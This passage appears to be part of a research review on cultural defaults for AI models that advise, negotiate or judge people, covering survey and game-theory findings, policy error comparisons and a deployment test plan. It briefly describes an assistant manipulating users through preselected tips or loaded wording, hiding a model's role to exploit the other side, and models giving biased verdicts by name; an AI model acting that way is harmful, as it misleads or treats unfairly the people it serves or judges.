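| Country | Individualism score | Would follow their own preference | Think most people would find that appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 38 | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 48 | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| South Africa | 65 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 23.9% | 21.8% |
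| United States | 91 | 22.9% | 26.8% |

A developer who set defaults from the individualism score would favour personal preference most for Americans and least for Brazilians, the reverse of what the participants chose. The percentages are rough because the sample averages 40 people per country. The scenarios were in English, concerned etiquette rather than money, and used preferences that GPT-4o invented.

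Personas didn't reliably improve predictions. When the models were told a person's country, age and gender, DeepSeek 7B's average error in predicting how often people follow their preference rose from 9.2 to 12.8 percentage points, while Qwen 3 4B's fell from 18.8 to 14.6. No model was good at identifying the scenarios that divided people; the best correlation was 0.24, from GPT-5.4-mini. A model giving advice may therefore present a disputed custom as confidently as a settled one.

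### Negotiating for a user

When a model negotiates and closes a deal by itself, the user has no chance to ignore a bad suggestion. Suppose an agent has 100 dollars to divide with another party. If the other party would accept 30, offering 50 costs the user 20 dollars. If the other party insists on 40, an offer of 30 is rejected and the user loses the 60 dollars they could have kept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) adds that firms can use agents to bargain with suppliers they could never deal with one by one, which multiplies any systematic error.

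*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured what people find appropriate when a language model plays the dictator game for someone. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated eleven ways of splitting £10, and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating. Half of them rated a human dictator's choices, and half rated those of a model acting for a human. Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But the group rating the model gave lower ratings to eight of the eleven splits, including the equal one.

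A month later, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject ultimatum offers. They rated rejecting a low offer as no more appropriate when a model had made it than when a person had, but they rated rejecting an offer above half as more appropriate when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. A model that offers 90 percent of the pot, as Llama 3.3 did when it played for itself, might therefore offend the people its offer was meant to please. Participants did not object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

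These are ratings, and behaviour can differ from them. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, recruited 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five games for money, and the other 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. Players sometimes faced another person and sometimes faced ChatGPT (the January 2023 version) deciding for that person.

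| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Trusts the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Average amount returned when trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular of five options, to match the other player | 69% | 60% |

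The lowest acceptable ultimatum offer barely moved, from 4.12 to 4.17, which fits Niszczota and Antoniou's finding about low offers.

Much of the loss can fall on the user. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 5 and a lone cooperator gets 1. At the cooperation rates in the table, a cooperator earns an average of 3.24 against people who think they face a person, and 2.96 against people who know they face ChatGPT. When players couldn't tell whether a model was involved, they behaved as they did towards people. A developer could exploit this by hiding the model, but that would withhold a fact that changes what the other side would choose.

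A better default can't remove the whole penalty. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three, with some players labelled as AI. Humans made every decision, yet in mixed groups the players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less. The gap was £0.16 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as a person's delegate.

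The penalty may also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared people in Japan and the United States deciding whether to reward a partner's trust. In the United States, 75 percent rewarded a human partner and 34 percent an AI. In Japan, the figures were 66 and 56 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A trusting agent would therefore have been exploited more in the American sample. The Japanese data are from 2021, before ChatGPT, so reactions in both countries could be different now.

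### Judging other people's conduct

A model that screens tenants or moderates a forum judges people who didn't choose it and may never see its instructions. A wrong default can damage their reputations and lead others to treat them worse.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models released between 2023 and early 2025 on 43,200 descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Given the other person's reputation, each model labelled the potential helper good or bad. All except Llama 2 7B agreed that helping a person with a good reputation is good and refusing is bad, but they disagreed about how to treat people with a bad reputation.

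Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who repeatedly decide whether to give something up to help someone else, who gains five times what the helper loses. The simulated people tend to copy strategies that earn more, and they judge one another by a fixed rule. The table shows four well-known rules. Under all four, people approve of helping someone with a good reputation and disapprove of refusing to.

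| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Cooperation when everyone shares one view of each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation also gets a bad reputation, whatever they do. Most models were between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging and produced the most cooperation of any model.

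When each simulated person kept a private opinion of everyone else, cooperation under Llama 3.3's rule fell to almost zero. Observers who thought badly of the person refused help saw the refusal as right, while those who thought well of that person saw it as wrong, so disagreements spread. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule was close to image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, and it sustained moderate cooperation whether opinions were private or shared. A rule that suits a platform with one shared rating could therefore fail in a community where people hear different gossip.

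Instructions can also have unintended effects. Telling models to maximize cooperation moved them towards image scoring, which does worse than simple standing when reputations are shared.

The simulation assumes that everyone adopts the same model's verdicts completely, which nobody has tested. Its percentages show that the choice of rule could matter, but they don't forecast how a real model would affect a society. The models' verdicts also varied with names that suggested a gender or region, so two people could receive different verdicts for the same act, which is the more immediate problem.

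### Four policies compared

A developer could use one global default, set a default for each country, infer preferences from the user's profile, or ask the user. A rough way to compare these options is to predict what one user would give in the invented countries A and B, where people give 40 and 20 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each.

| Policy | Prediction for a user from A | Average squared error, both countries |
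|---|---|---|
| Global default | 30 | 500 |
| Default by country | 40 | 400 |
| Inference from profile (the exaggerated personas) | 45 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 | 450 |
| Asking the user | 40 + 0.6 × (earlier answer − 40) | 256 |

The first three errors all include the within-country variance of 400, and the global default adds the between-country variance of 100. The personas add 5² for exaggerating the difference between countries and another 5² for random variation. Asking reduces the within-country variance to 400 × (1 − 0.6²) = 256.

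This calculation assumes that the countries have equal populations, that the developer knows their true averages, and that the user has already answered the same question once. It also assumes that two answers by the same person correlate at 0.6 within each country, and that the best prediction is a straight-line function of the earlier answer. Squared error counts giving too much and giving too little as equally bad, but in a negotiation one is often worse than the other.

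The 0.6 is probably too high. When Park and colleagues had Americans repeat the dictator game after two weeks, the correlation was 0.45, which would give an error of 319. Their simulations based on a two-hour interview correlated at only 0.13 with what people gave, which would reduce the error from 400 to 393 at best. Asking one direct question is therefore much more useful here than building a long profile.

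The system shouldn't just copy the earlier answer, though, because part of it is noise. If a user from A once gave 10 percent, the best prediction is 22. With a correlation of 0.45, copying the earlier answer would produce an error of 440, which is worse than using the country average.

Once the system has an answer, the user's country adds little. The error is 269 when the system predicts from the answer and the global average, and 256 when it also knows the country. The global default in the table is also better than many models' default. A model that always gives half would have an error of 900, because people in these two countries give only 30 percent on average.

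Apart from how well it predicts, a global default treats everyone alike and is easy to inspect, so it is reasonable when little is at stake. Country data are most useful for facts about other people, such as the tip a waiter expects, which a user's own preferences can't reveal. But the relevant country may be the waiter's rather than the user's. Inference from a profile is the weakest option because it can add errors that the user never sees.

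For advice and negotiation, it is best for the model to ask users what they want and tell them what others are likely to expect. When the model judges other people, the user's preference shouldn't decide the verdict. The people subject to the rule the model applies should help choose it and be able to appeal.

### Objections to asking

Answering questions takes time, and some people are better at it than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that bargained for them, and found that outcomes varied with who had written the instructions. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

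Users may need to answer only a few questions if the system asks about the decision itself. In the example, one answer reduces the error from 400 to 256, and a second reduces it only to 220. General questions may help less. Dvorak and colleagues let people personalize ChatGPT with seven choices such as "selfishness or altruism", but this did not improve how other players treated it.

In a more practical trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each in December 2025. Claude agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again. The employees were broadly satisfied, although one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. Developers should therefore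 check that users' interview answers change what the agent does, because otherwise the interview only gives users a false sense of control.

Asking also creates opportunities to manipulate users. A shop's assistant could preselect a generous tip or describe a low offer as "greedy". The developer can limit this by varying the order of the options, preselecting none and showing what each would cost. Users may also claim to be more generous than they are, which is a reason to ask about a specific sum and let them change the answer later.

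The privacy objection is strongest in negotiation, because someone who learns the lowest price a user will accept can offer exactly that. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated disputes where revealing a user's limits or weaknesses changes what the other side concedes. An agent that asks a user about their limits should use the answer only for the current task, keep it from the other side and delete it afterwards. Refusing to ask doesn't protect privacy if the system infers the same information from the user's purchases or messages.

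Finally, a user may ask the model to do something that harms others, such as lie to the other side in a negotiation. As with the farmers' fines, the developer has to rule out such actions before asking. Some conflict will remain, because a user may legitimately want a hard bargain that leaves the other person worse off.

### A test plan for deployment

A developer can test a default before releasing it in a new country, and should set the pass marks before seeing the results.

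1. Collect local human data on the intended task. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a random sample of 400 people estimates the country's average to within about 2 points. Some participants should answer again after two weeks, to show how much of the variation is stable. For negotiation, the sample should also include people who know they are facing an AI. Keep the data unpublished so that later models can't learn the answers.

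2. Test the exact model version, system prompt and role that users will encounter. Record individual moves as well as final results, because *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that similar total gains can hide different behaviour. In that study, people made concessions out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

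3. Run the test in every language that local users write in, including English where they use it. Native speakers should check that the translations keep the same payoffs and goals, since a small change in wording can look like a cultural difference.

4. Compare errors within the country by region, language, age and income, and look at people far from the average. A default that suits the capital may fail elsewhere.

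5. Drop the persona unless it clearly beats the local average on held-out people. A reasonable threshold is a 5 percent reduction in squared error, from 400 to 380 in the example. This requires a correlation of at least 0.22 within the country, which Park and colleagues' interview simulations did not reach in any game.

6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model or system prompt, and go back to the previous version if the new one fails. The human data need updating too, because people's reactions to AI may change as they use it more.
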